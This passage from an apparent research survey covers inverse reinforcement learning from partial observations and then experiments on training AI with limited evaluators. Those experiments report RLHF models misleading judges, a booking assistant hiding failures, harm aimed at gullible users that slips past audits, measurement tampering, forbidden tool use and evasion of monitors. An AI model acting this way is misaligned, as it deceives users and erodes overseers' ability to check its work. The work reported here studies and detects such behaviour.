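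Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, study people who have views about how an automated system should decide in general but are asked only about single cases. Suppose a food bank asks two volunteers whether a delivery should go to a family in the north of the city or to an equally needy family in the south. One volunteer doesn't care. The other cares very much that both areas receive equal amounts overall, but this doesn't tell her where any single delivery should go. If they have to answer anyway, both may choose at random, and no number of such questions will show the difference. Flanigan and Si prove that comparisons of single cases can't reveal the strongest priorities of this kind, even when the learning method allows for them. Asking about whole rules, such as whether to alternate deliveries or send them all north, would reveal them.

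Forced choices can also hide inner conflict. In Flanigan and Si's examples, a person may be unable to choose between saving her mother and saving 1,000 strangers, and may also have no preference between saving an old sandwich and a plastic bag. A learner that requires an answer may get arbitrary ones to both questions. In their simulations, learners needed considerably fewer questions when people could report that they were undecided. Flanigan and Si still represent each priority as a preference ordering over whole decision rules, so their argument doesn't show that values aren't preferences.

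The main reply to these objections is that a learner must also get any richer model of values from something observable. Flanigan and Si suggest asking people to describe their priorities in words and using those descriptions to interpret their choices, but a description is also behaviour. If the woman who gave in to her family says she is ambitious, and would say and do the same in any situation a learner could arrange, the argument about two worlds with the same data also applies to thick models.

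Edelman and colleagues answer that learning preferences already depends on a theory of value. A learner could ask someone to make infinitely many comparisons, and choosing useful ones requires some idea of what people care about. Finding out whether someone values integrity, for example, requires recognizing that questions about keeping promises under pressure are relevant. A richer model can therefore help by suggesting better questions. It might lead a learner to ask the woman whether she would still want the promotion if her family never heard about it. A learner designed only to find her ranking of jobs would have no reason to ask this.

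## Experiments on recovering goals from incomplete records of behaviour

Researchers who program a robot to pursue a goal know which goal a learning algorithm should infer from the robot's behaviour. They can hide part of that behaviour and measure how well the algorithm infers the goal from the rest. A person's true goal is harder to check, so most of these experiments use robots or simulations.

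### Patrols seen through a doorway

Bogert and Doshi (2014), in *Multi-Robot Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Occlusion with Interactions*, had a robot watch two others patrol a hallway. The watcher could see only part of their route from a side room. It then had to reach a goal without either patroller detecting it, so it inferred their reward functions, worked out their policies, and predicted where each would be at every later step.

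The watcher knew the map, the patrollers' possible actions, and the one-in-three chance that an action would fail. It also knew that each reward function was a weighted sum of a few features, such as moving on or turning around at a particular place, but it did not know the weights. It chose them by the principle of maximum entropy, which means using the most spread-out probability distribution over policies that reproduces how often it saw each feature, without assuming anything further. Bogert and Doshi counted only features in places that the watcher could see.

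The patrollers also got in each other's way. When they met in a narrow corridor, one might stop while the other sidestepped, which neither would have done alone. Bogert and Doshi therefore modelled each meeting as a small game. If a meeting happened out of sight, the watcher considered several ways the patrollers could have passed each other and gave more weight to those that best matched the movements it did see.

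Accuracy was the share of states in which the watcher predicted the right action. When the watcher modelled the meetings, its accuracy rose as it saw more of the route. When it didn't model them, its accuracy gradually fell, and a watcher that saw the whole route did no better than one that saw a tenth of it. A wider view took in more of the meetings, and a watcher with no model of them couldn't fit both the meetings and the rest of the patrol with the same policy.

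In trials with physical robots, the watcher saw about a tenth of the area and reached the goal undetected in up to about 60% of runs, which was not significantly different from the simulations. But success rates also depend on luck and on how fast the watcher computes, not just on how well it learns. *A Framework and Method for Online Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) compares two learners on the same task. One processed all its data together and never succeeded in more than 40% of runs, while the other updated its estimate as data arrived and succeeded in about 65% with a full view. Given long demonstrations, they learned about equally well, so much of the difference probably came from speed.

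Accuracy is a more direct measure, but it is lenient because it compares actions rather than weights. A watcher that predicted every move correctly might still be wrong about what the patrollers would do if someone blocked a corridor.

### Filling in the hidden stretches

If the patrollers turn around only when they are out of sight, counting visible features gives the learner no information about the weight on turning. The learner can still infer turns from the patrollers' absences. Suppose a patroller leaves the view heading north and returns six steps later heading south. It must have turned around, but it may have moved two cells, made two quarter turns and come back, or moved one cell, waited for two steps, made the same turns and come back.

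Bogert, Lin and colleagues use such clues in *Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Hidden Data* by alternating between two calculations. The learner starts with a guess at the weights and computes the probability of each way of completing the hidden stretch, given what it observed before and after. It then uses these probabilities to average the feature counts over the completions, and fits new weights to the averages. It repeats both calculations with the new weights until the weights stop changing. This can end at a poor solution, so the learner runs the procedure from several random guesses and keeps the result with the highest entropy.

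In one of their tests, volunteers sorted 24 balls into two bins while cameras tracked their arms. Some balls were soft clay, a stand-in for ripe fruit, and the volunteers had to grip them gently. Nothing recorded the force of their grip, but gentle grips took longer on average, and the learner's model included the duration of each action. A robot arm that learned from these records sorted the balls and handled the soft ones gently. If both grips had taken equally long and left no other trace, the records would have fitted a rough sorter as well as a careful one.

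Listing every possible completion of a gap in the record soon becomes impractical. With four possible actions, a hidden stretch of ten steps allows about a million sequences for one patroller and a trillion for two. In *Scaling Expectation-Maximization for Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Multiple Robots under Occlusion*, Bogert and Doshi therefore sample completions. The learner fills the gaps at random, then repeatedly redraws one patroller's position and action at one time step, given its current guesses about everything else. It averages over many such draws instead of over the full list.

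The experiments used 230 simulations at each level of visibility, and the learner was told how the patrollers behaved when they met. When little of the route was visible, sampling predicted the patrollers' actions significantly better than ignoring the hidden part. Redrawing three time steps at once, or both patrollers together, often ran past the 25-minute limit when much of the route was hidden. Because sampling takes time, a cruder approximation can work better under a deadline.

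Other sensors can also fill in part of the behaviour that is hidden from view. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Under Noisy Observations* (2017), the watcher has a microphone and uses the loudness of a patroller's movements as evidence while the patroller is out of sight.

### Whether a fragment is enough

A learner can return a set of feature weights even when the record doesn't determine them. *Inverse Optimal Control with Incomplete Observations* (Jin, Kulić and colleagues, 2018) gives a four-step test for whether the record does. The demonstrator minimises a cost (a negative reward) made up of weighted features. The learner is given a list of r candidate features and a model of how the controls change the state, and has to find the features' weights, ω. It observes every state and control in one unbroken fragment of an optimal trajectory, and nothing before or after it.

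1. On an optimal trajectory, no small change to a state or control can lower the total cost at a first approximation. This gives an equation for every state and every control. Besides the weights, the equations contain a vector λₖ for each step k, which measures how the cost from that step onwards would change if the state were slightly different.
2. The equation for each state links λₖ to λₖ₊₁. By substituting one into the next, the learner eliminates all of these vectors except the one just after the fragment ends. That last vector, λ, stands for the entire unseen future.
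3. What remains is H·(ω, λ) = 0. The recovery matrix H contains only quantities that the learner can calculate from the fragment. It has a column for each of the r weights and each of the n state variables, and as many rows per observed step as there are controls.
4. If the rank of H is r + n − 1, every solution is a multiple of the same one, so the fragment determines the weights up to a common factor. If the rank is lower, different weights may also fit, and the learner needs to see more.

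Suppose a robot is travelling along a line to its dock. Its distance after step k is xₖ = xₖ₋₁ + uₖ, where uₖ is its movement. Each step costs a·xₖ² + b·uₖ². Two observed steps give

2a(x₁ + x₂) + 2b·u₁ + λ = 0,

2a·x₂ + 2b·u₂ + λ = 0.

Subtracting one equation from the other removes the unknown future and leaves a·x₁ = b(u₂ − u₁). If the robot moves from 8 to 4 and then to 2, x₁ is 4, u₁ is −4 and u₂ is −2. Then 4a = 2b, so b is twice a, and two steps are enough to find the ratio. A learner that assumed nothing came after the fragment would set λ to zero and wrongly conclude from the second equation that a and b are equal.

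The same test detects useless data. If the robot is already at the dock, every x and u is zero, and both equations reduce to λ = 0. Any a and b will then fit, no matter how long we watch the robot sit there.

The rank can also show that the list of features is incomplete. If the list includes all the features that matter, the rank never exceeds r + n − 1. If the rank reaches r + n, only zero weights fit, so the list is missing something. But with a long list, two different combinations of features may each explain the whole trajectory, in which case no fragment of it can reach the required rank.

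Measurement noise makes the exact rank of H uninformative, so Jin and colleagues compare its two smallest singular values, which show how close the matrix is to having a lower rank. The learner accepts a fragment once the ratio of these two values passes a threshold, such as 100. The results below are from a simulated two-jointed robot arm moving for 2,000 steps.

| Standard deviation of noise | Candidate features | Average steps needed | Average relative error in weights |
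|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 2 | 65 | 0.0018 |
| 0.0001 | 2 | 101 | 0.0017 |
| 0.001 | 2 | 289 | 0.0010 |
| 0.0001 | 4 | 244 | 0.0022 |
| 0.0001 | 6 | 414 | 0.0032 |

More noise did not increase the error, because the test then required a longer fragment. Irrelevant features also increased the length required, but the learner gave weights close to zero to all features except the two in the arm's objective.

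On a simpler simulated system with three weights, the method recovered the weights from around 20 of the 100 steps, wherever the fragment began. Earlier methods, which did not account for the steps after the fragment, needed about 25 steps if the fragment started at the beginning and 60 if it started two steps later. When it started later still, they converged on wrong weights, one of them with the wrong sign, until the fragment reached the end of the trajectory.

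All of these demonstrators were designed to act optimally. If a person moved even a little clumsily, their movements would not satisfy the equations in the first step of the test. Jin and colleagues left human movement for future work.

### Demonstrators with a partial view

The demonstrator may also see only part of the world. In a version of a standard test problem, a tiger is behind one of two doors and a prize worth 10 is behind the other. A woman can listen for growls, open a door, or leave with nothing. Each growl seems to come from the correct side 85% of the time. Once she has heard two more growls from the left than from the right, the odds that the tiger is on the left are about 32 to 1. If she then opens the right-hand door, her penalty for meeting the tiger can be at most 321, because with a larger penalty she would do better to leave.

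If she heard correctly only 70% of the time, and knew it, the odds would be 5.4 to 1 and the limit would be 54. The learner can't interpret her choice without knowing how reliable her information was.

Choi and Kim (2011), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Partially Observable Environments*, give the learner the demonstrator's complete POMDP except for the reward function. In one of their two settings, the learner also has a record of what the demonstrator observed and did, so it can calculate her belief at every step. The remaining problem resembles ordinary IRL, with beliefs in place of states. They tested their algorithms on small benchmark problems, including the tiger problem.

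Experimenters usually have no record of what an animal perceived, and the animal may also misunderstand the task. Kwon and colleagues (2020), in *Inverse Rational Control with Partially Observable Continuous Nonlinear Dynamics*, assume that the animal acts rationally according to its own, possibly flawed, model of the world. They train a single policy that takes the parameters of that model and of the reward as inputs, so it can imitate a range of animals. Then they treat the animal's perceptions as unknown and search for the parameters that make its recorded actions most likely. The method recovered the true parameters of simulated agents, but those agents were rational in the sense the method assumes, so the tests can't show whether real animals are.

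Krishnamurthy extends the economic tests of rational choice to agents who decide when to stop gathering evidence, with the aim of reconstructing the penalties they face for continuing and for stopping.

### Separating false beliefs from goals

In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016) let the learner infer a person's false beliefs along with what she wants. In the earlier example, someone walks to a café that has already closed. Suppose the learner starts with a 50% probability that she prefers this café and, independently, a 50% probability that she believes it is open. She goes there 90% of the time if she prefers it and thinks it is open, and 10% of the time otherwise. After seeing her go, the learner should assign an 83% probability to her preferring the café. A learner that assumed she knew about the closure would stay at 50%.

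Evans and colleagues also showed people the same kinds of choices that they gave their model. Like the model, people attributed some of the choices to false beliefs or lapses of self-control. This supports the model as an account of how people interpret each other, but it doesn't show that either the people or the model correctly inferred the chooser's real preferences.

In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) separate people's beliefs from their goals by first watching them on tasks where the goal is known. Their method uses systematic mistakes on those tasks to estimate how a person thinks the controls work, then uses that estimate to interpret the person's actions when the goal is unknown. They tested it in simulations and with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the spacecraft game that Hong and colleagues also used. The software estimated what effect each player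 expected an action to have, then took an action that would actually have that effect.

The tasks with known goals provide information that Armstrong and Mindermann proved cannot come from behaviour alone. This information helps only if people keep the same beliefs in the new task. For example, a player who learned from the practice rounds would no longer make the mistakes that the software corrected.

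### Telling motives apart

An observer may still be unsure why a person acted, even when that person had correct beliefs and a full view of her situation. Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) study this in *Inferring Hidden Motives*, where a person chooses between two options that each pay her and a stranger. She may give to the stranger because she values the stranger's gain, or because she dislikes having more than the stranger.

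Many experiments ask people to divide a fixed sum with a stranger, and generosity and egalitarianism can then look identical. Suppose a generous woman values each dollar the stranger receives as much as 60 cents of her own, while for an egalitarian woman, each dollar by which she is ahead is as bad as losing 30 cents.

| Choice (own payment, stranger's payment) | Gain from switching, generous woman | Gain from switching, egalitarian woman |
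|---|---|---|
| From (5, 1) to (4, 2) | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| From (5, 1) to (4, 3) | 0.2 | −0.1 |

The first choice divides a fixed six dollars, and no number of such choices would tell the women apart as long as they stayed ahead. As with records from several environments, a different kind of choice helps, in this case one where the total varies. Stanley and colleagues drew every payment at random from the whole numbers one to five, which allows 625 different games.

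Their learner starts with a probability distribution over motives and updates it by the Boltzmann formula after each choice. In simulations, the learner converged on the chooser's true preferences. People also predicted the choices of artificial agents whose preferences the researchers had set. The learner described these predictions better than alternative models that did not update in this way or that sorted others into fixed types.

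Nobody knows the true weights for human choosers. Stanley and colleagues chose a function with seven parameters from 526 candidates and estimated that people typically valued their own payment about nine times as much as a stranger's. If a function has no separate term for generosity, a generous person will appear to dislike inequality. Comparing many candidate functions reduces this risk, but only for motives that at least one function can represent. The games exclude reputation and reciprocity by design, so the estimates don't cover much of what makes people generous at home or at work.

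### A room after people have left

A robot may have no record of anyone's behaviour and see only the room as people left it. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah et al., 2019) presents an algorithm that uses the state of the room as evidence of those people's preferences. For each possible reward function, it calculates how likely a person with those preferences would have been to leave the room as it is.

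In the example of the vase on the dirty floor, an owner who doesn't care about the vase steers fast on 71% of evenings. Each fast clean has a one-in-ten chance of breaking the vase, so it has an 11% chance of surviving 30 evenings. An owner who does care, with v at 20, steers fast on only 29% of evenings, and the vase's chance of surviving is 41%. Suppose a new robot saw none of the 30 evenings and initially thought the two owners equally likely. If it finds the vase intact, it should be 79% sure that the owner cares. If the vase is intact after 100 evenings, it should be 99% sure.

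Shah and colleagues tested the idea in small simulated worlds. In one, a vase stood intact where a person taking the shortest route would have hit it. The robot inferred that people avoid breaking vases and walked around the vase, although its stated objective was only to reach the destination. In other worlds, it inferred how people wanted things arranged as well as what they wanted left alone.

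The method failed when the vase was far from anywhere the person would have walked. Like the vase in the cupboard, this vase would have survived whether or not anyone cared about it, so its condition contained no information about whether the person did, and the robot broke it.

The calculation needs a model of how the room changes and an estimate of how long people have been acting in it. If it assumes the wrong history, its conclusions can be wrong. For example, if the owner moved in yesterday, an intact vase is weak evidence that they care about keeping it intact. A pile of old newspapers may reflect a busy month more than a wish to keep them.

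Lindner and colleagues (2021), in *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past*, replaced the exact calculation with learned models that work backwards from the present state. Their method reproduced some skills of simulated robots from a single state that a skilled robot had reached.

### What the learners knew in advance

These learners could reason about what they didn't see because they had a model of the hallway, the arm or the woman's hearing. Some later work assumes less prior knowledge. In *Toward Estimating Others' Transition Models Under Occlusion for Multi-Robot IRL*, Bogert and Doshi no longer tell the watcher how often the patrollers' actions fail. In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Process for Inverse RL in Partially-Controlled Environments* (2022), a robot learning to sort produce has to work from sensor data. Its method outperformed several others, and only a learner with perfect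 knowledge of the trajectory did better.

The worlds were also small, and their reward functions had few unknowns. The patrollers' reward functions in the sampling experiments had three features, as did that of a simulated fugitive hidden in a forest in work by Bogert, Lin and colleagues. On Jin and colleagues' arm, increasing the number of candidate features from two to six quadrupled the length of the fragment needed, even though the added features did not affect the movement. A household robot would have to consider many more features, and its designers could not check the weights it inferred against known values, because they would not have set those values themselves.

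## Experiments on training AI systems with limited evaluators

In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained a simulated robot hand to grasp a ball by asking people which of two short videos looked more like grasping. The hand settled between the camera and the ball, where it only looked as if it was holding the ball. The researchers then made depth easier to judge by adding lines to the scene. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists camera-angle tricks, rewritten tests and altered logs as cases where a system changes the medium through which people oversee it.

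A second camera would have shown what the hand was actually doing. Faults in a long argument or a program take more work to find. Later experiments measured what happens when evaluators don't have time to find them or never see the evidence.

### Approval without accuracy

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested whether ordinary RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to catch. It used two tasks with known right answers. In the first, a model received a passage of about 5,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Groups of three to five people with no time limit had already settled which answer was right. In the second, a model wrote a Python program, which counted as correct only if it passed all of the problem's unit tests (checks that run the program on a given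 input). Each problem had 34 tests on average.

The training rewards were automatic stand-ins for human judgement. For question answering, Wen and colleagues tried two reward models, one fitted to people's judgements of answers and arguments on the same task and the other to general preferences from ChatbotArena, a website where users compare two chatbots' replies. For programming, they had too few human judgements to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two simplest unit tests. In a pilot study, people had checked programs in much the same way, writing two or three simple tests each. The correlation between this crude reward and human verdicts was 0.59, compared with 0.63 between two people's verdicts and only 0.49 between actual correctness and human verdicts.

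People then judged outputs from before and after RLHF without knowing which were which. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes for each answer, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes for each program. They earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | False-positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
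| Questions, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that judges accepted. Wen and colleagues calculated it only on problems that both versions of the model got wrong. With two answers to choose from, random guessing is wrong half the time, so the judges in the first row ended up doing worse than chance.

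A higher false-positive rate makes an approval weaker evidence that a program is correct. If half of all programs are correct and judges approve 80% of those, an approved program has a 73% chance of being correct at a false-positive rate of 29.6%, and a 63% chance at 47.9%.

In Lang and colleagues' terms, this is deceptive inflation, because both approval and overestimation rose. The wrong answers came with more consistent arguments and more convincing (sometimes invented) evidence. The wrong programs were harder to read and more often passed the judges' own tests. Judges spent slightly longer on the programs written after RLHF (558 seconds against 540) and still made more mistakes, so carelessness doesn't explain the result. The error rate rose for 71%, 76% and 90% of judges in the three cases, so a few gullible judges don't explain it either. Wen and colleagues also trained models directly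 on correctness, which made them more accurate and made their remaining mistakes far less likely to mislead people. The problem was therefore the reward, not reinforcement learning itself.

Even a careful evaluator can't detect some failures. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a booking assistant whose simulated users couldn't see that its booking tool had failed. The users tended to respond badly when the assistant mentioned an error. After training, it mostly reported that the booking had succeeded, or discouraged the user from booking at all. Training produced much the same behaviour as in Lang and colleagues' calculated example of an assistant with suppressed error messages.

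### Harm to a small share of users

No user could see the booking failure. Williams and colleagues also asked what happens when only a few people give feedback that rewards harm.

The experiments began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that had already undergone safety training. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, who gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Training then made the approved replies more likely and the disapproved ones less likely, and the next round began with the updated model. In one setting, which resembled therapy, some users approved of replies that encouraged a harmful habit, while the rest approved of sound advice. Even when the first group made up only 2% of users, the model learned to encourage the habit in that group while still giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

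A simple calculation shows why such a small group is enough. Suppose a harmful reply gains g in feedback from each easily influenced user and loses l from each of the others. A model that must treat everyone alike gains from the harmful reply only if

0.02g > 0.98l,

so g would have to be more than 49 times l. If the conversation reveals which kind of user is present, the model can give the harmful reply to the first group alone, and any positive g will do. In most of the experiments, the background information for these users implied that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot. But Williams and colleagues report that the effect did not depend on that particular cue.

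Such behaviour is also hard to find. An auditor who reads 100 randomly chosen conversations has a 13% chance of seeing none from a group that makes up 2% of users. Williams and colleagues ran their trained models through standard tests for toxicity and sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear). When 2% of users were easily influenced, the trained models scored no differently from the original model. The tests didn't contain the cues that triggered the harmful replies.

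The obvious remedies only partly worked. Adding general safety data, up to three quarters of the training data, did little to reduce the harm in the therapy setting but improved the test scores, which is arguably worse than doing nothing. Using another language model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped. In the booking task, the assistant stopped falsely reporting success but then steered more users away from booking, which the filtering model was less likely to catch.

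When Williams and colleagues had the trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it nearly always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. This written reasoning is weak evidence of intent, because it may not reflect how the model arrived at its reply. But it suggests that a reviewer who looks for openly harmful reasoning will miss much of the harmful advice.

### How closely these evaluators resemble real ones

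Wen and colleagues' judges had three minutes for a passage of 5,000 tokens, which would take about a quarter of an hour to read once at ordinary speed, so they had to decide after seeing a fraction of it. They mostly lacked time, since people without a time limit had found the right answers. The limits are still not absurd, because, as Wen and colleagues point out, much public feedback on chatbots comes from anonymous users who may spend a minute on it. A company that pays specialists to check answers for an hour would presumably see a smaller effect, but the experiment doesn't show how much smaller, because it varied neither the time limits nor the judges' skill.

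The timed judges also had no part in the training, which used automatic rewards, and evaluated the models' output only afterwards. Training on a flawed reward model does not necessarily make a system more convincing to people, and in many earlier cases it produced output that was obviously bad. Here the flaws in the reward were similar enough to the flaws in hurried human judgement that the training also made the models more convincing to the judges.

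The users in Williams and colleagues' experiment were language models following instructions, so the results can't show how many real people would reward harmful advice. The researchers concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, including one in which users who go ahead with a harmful action have a good experience and rate the chatbot well. They argue that even a small share of such people would be enough for the concern to apply, and that training on real people in these situations would be expensive and ethically doubtful. The booking task is easier to defend because it requires only that users can't see a failed tool call. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew an overly flattering ChatGPT update, which makes it harder to dismiss the general concern as an artefact of simulation.

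Paid evaluators are safer than users in one respect. A model usually has no information about the person who will rate its reply, so it can learn only tricks that work on evaluators in general. This protection doesn't apply when the evaluators hold the conversations themselves.

All of these models were small. Williams and colleagues found similar behaviour in Google's Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, so it is not specific to one model. But today's leading systems are far more capable. They make fewer mistakes on tasks of this difficulty, and their mistakes may be harder to spot.

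### Rating the outcome instead of the promise

If evaluators make mistakes because they have to guess what will happen, they could give feedback after seeing the outcome instead. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compared feedback given straight after a conversation with feedback given after a simulated outcome. In its main setting, a chatbot advised shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but couldn't see the products' features. Not buying was worth 0, and buying a product that failed the requirement was worth −1. Buying a suitable product was worth the lowest price of any suitable option divided by the price paid, so overpaying lowered the value.

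Suppose a television has a 20% chance of meeting the shopper's requirement, and a suitable purchase scores 1 while an unsuitable one scores −1. Buying it scores 0.2 − 0.8 = −0.6 on average. If a chatbot persuades the shopper that the chance is 90%, she expects 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and a rating collected at that moment rewards the exaggeration. Liang and colleagues' method draws the outcome from a simulator that has no access to the conversation. A purchase then averages −0.6 whatever the chatbot claimed, and honest advice that leads the shopper to buy nothing scores better.

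They argue that this works even with an inaccurate simulator, because its errors don't depend on what the chatbot said. That is true for a given purchase, but the chatbot also influences which purchase people make. If the simulator put the television's chance at 60%, buying it would appear to be worth 0.2, and training would favour persuading people to buy it. The method removes the reward for making a product sound better than the simulator rates it, but leaves the reward for selling a product that the simulator overrates.

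Liang and colleagues used a language model in place of the shoppers and the judge during training. With immediate feedback, satisfaction rose during training while true value fell below zero, but with simulated outcomes both rose. They then recruited 200 people to shop with one of the two resulting chatbots. Participants rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether a purchase met their requirement, and could return what they had bought.

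| | Chatbot trained on immediate feedback | Chatbot trained on simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before the outcome | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True value | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Rate of returns | 64% | 23% |

The two chatbots received almost the same ratings before the outcome, so a company that collected only those ratings would have had no reason to prefer the second chatbot. For the first chatbot, these ratings also had no significant correlation with the true value of the decision.

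This is better evidence about people than a purely simulated study can give, though the participants went through only ten scenarios, with replies written in advance. The outcome, whether a television had 8K resolution, was also unusually easy to reveal, whereas career advice may take decades to prove right or wrong. A simulator can predict what will happen in that time, but the evaluator is then judging the prediction. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulation may not capture long chains of consequences.

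After training on shopping alone, the second model also did better on a general test of truthfulness. Its average score for avoiding invented facts was 0.50, compared with 0.44 before training and 0.43 for the model trained on immediate feedback.

### Detecting altered measurements

Looking at outcomes helps only if the instruments that measure them are reliable. *Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) introduces four text datasets in which several measurements may all wrongly indicate success. In one, short programs put a diamond in a vault and then let a robber and a protector act on it. Three measurements indicate whether the diamond still seems to be there. When all three are positive, the case is a real positive if the diamond is in the vault and a fake positive if it is gone.

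In this small, testable version of eliciting latent knowledge, a detector has to tell real positives from fake ones without seeing the truth about the difficult cases. It gets a trusted set of simple examples, in which the measurements always match the facts, and a larger untrusted set with only the measurements. The diamond experiment had 5,000 trusted and 20,000 untrusted training examples. Of the untrusted examples, 40% were real positives and 10% were fake, so the diamond was missing in one in five of the examples whose measurements were all positive. On the trusted examples, "the diamond is there" and "all the measurements are positive" give the same answers, but the detector has to learn the first.

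Roger and colleagues trained language models to predict the measurements, then trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the models' internal activity. One probe learned to recognise cases in which the measurements disagreed, since disagreement suggests that someone tampered with only some of the instruments. They hoped the probe would also respond to cases in which someone had tampered with all of them.

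Each detector's score was the probability that it ranked a random real positive above a random fake one, which is 50% for guessing. On the diamonds, four methods beat the simple alternatives. On stories about an AI system trying to reach a profit target, the probe for disagreement did best but was far from perfect, although a probe trained on the true answers was nearly perfect. The programming collection came closest to a problem that developers face, which is recognising wrong programs that pass all their tests. No method improved much on the simple ones in that collection. Its examples also lacked cases in which a failed attempt leaves strong evidence behind, which the disagreement probe needs.

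People or language models following prompts wrote all the tampering in these collections, and no system learned it through training, which may matter a great deal. Wen and colleagues tried a probe on a "sleeper agent", a model that other researchers had trained to write flawed programs when a trigger appeared. Earlier work had reported a score of 99.3% for this kind of probe. On the model that had become misleading through ordinary RLHF, the best version of the probe they found did little better than guessing. This may be because a model represents a planted fault distinctly but contains nothing that marks its mistakes as mistakes when training has merely made them more persuasive.

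### A monitor that trains alongside the agent

If the evidence is somewhere in the record of what a system did, a second system can read the whole record and report what it finds. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, set this up as a game. An agent carries out a task and earns a reward R_obs based on the part that an evaluator sees. A monitor reads the full trajectory and either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports none. A fixed verifier then scores the monitor's report:

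- c if it correctly exposes a deception,
- 0 if it correctly reports that there was none,
- −c if it is wrong either way.

If V is the verifier's score, the monitor tries to maximise V and the agent tries to maximise R_obs − λV, where λ sets the size of the penalty.

Li and colleagues call an outcome of the game faithful if the monitor reports correctly and the agent doesn't deceive. They prove that, with a perfect verifier, every equilibrium is faithful under two conditions. First, some honest policy must be among the best under the true reward. Second, for every deceptive policy, the expected penalty must exceed the extra overestimation that the policy gains compared with that honest one.

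In Lang and colleagues' example, an assistant hides failed installations. Hiding appeared to earn 4.5, compared with 3.5 for normal logging, and increased overestimation by 1.5. If c is 1 and only the failed half of the hidden installations counts as deception, the expected penalty is 0.5λ, so the condition requires a λ above 3. This is more than necessary, since any λ above 2 already brings the payoff for hiding below 3.5.

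Real verifiers make mistakes, so let ε be the largest gap, over all possible trajectories and reports, between the verifier's average score and the correct one. Under perfect scoring, a correct report scores at least c higher than an incorrect one about the same trajectory. Errors can shrink that difference by at most 2ε, so if ε is below c/2, the correct report still earns the monitor more. If the penalty also meets a stricter condition, every equilibrium remains faithful.

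The experiments used agents with four or eight billion parameters and an eight-billion-parameter verifier. In a role-playing task, agents with a concealed motive or mistake had to answer a user's questions about it. In a question-answering task and an online shopping task, they had access to forbidden tools that made success easier. Agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning for task success used the forbidden tool on almost every question. The table compares the game with the best alternative for each agent.

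| Agent | Deception in role-play (alternative, game) | Questions answered without the forbidden tool | Shopping tasks completed without forbidden tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 60.4%, 6.3% | 21.3%, 38.2% | 17.2%, 67.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.4%, 9.4% | 27.6%, 46.8% | 15.6%, 79.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.1%, 7.2% | 37.6%, 47.4% | 80.5%, 85.9% |

The average gains are 26.0, 15.3 and 39.8 percentage points, but they vary a lot between agents. The shopping gain is 50 and 64 points for the two smaller agents and only 5 for the largest, which had done almost as well with an untrained monitor. A three-billion-parameter monitor worked about as well as a larger one on the largest agent, which is encouraging for overseeing strong systems with weaker ones. However, in role-play, agents that admitted their mistakes got lower scores from the reward model than agents trained on that score alone.

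Fixed monitors did worse because agents adapted to them. Deception fell early in training, then rose again once a deceptive answer had escaped detection and earned a reward. When the monitor was trained too, it could keep up with the agents.

However, the verifier stays fixed, and the guarantee depends on its ability to determine from the record whether an accusation is true. The method therefore doesn't cover harm that left no trace in the record. The limit on the verifier's errors is also a worst-case limit, but Li and colleagues report an ε of 0.176c for their main verifier, which is twice its average rate of rejecting valid accusations (8.79%). The average could be this low even if the verifier always rejected valid accusations of one kind of deception. The monitor would then gain nothing by reporting that kind, and the agent could practise it without penalty. Wang and colleagues describe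 this as a common danger when evaluators and the systems they judge adapt to each other, because they can settle on shared blind spots instead of removing them.

### Following the task or following the grader

An agent may behave honestly under a good grader because it has learned to be honest, or because it has learned what the grader punishes. Both kinds of agent behave identically as long as the grader rewards what the developers intended. Telling them apart requires creating a situation where the grader's rewards differ from what the developers intended. Similarly, watching the robot's owner with a broken charger made it possible to distinguish between rewards that fitted the original record equally well.

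Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, introduced the disagreement by training two copies of the model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. For one copy, the documents implied that the automatic grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they implied the reverse. The documents described only what the grader rewards and what the leadership prefers, never how AI systems behave, so that the model had no behaviour to copy. Telling a model directly what its grader rewards works less well, because models sometimes recognise the statement as a test.

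Højmark and colleagues used two checkpoints, or saved versions, from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. They gave both checkpoints a coding task that the models could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to be honest.

| Checkpoint | Promise broken when the grader rewards completion | Promise broken when the grader rewards honesty |
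|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% |
| Later | 87% | 9% |

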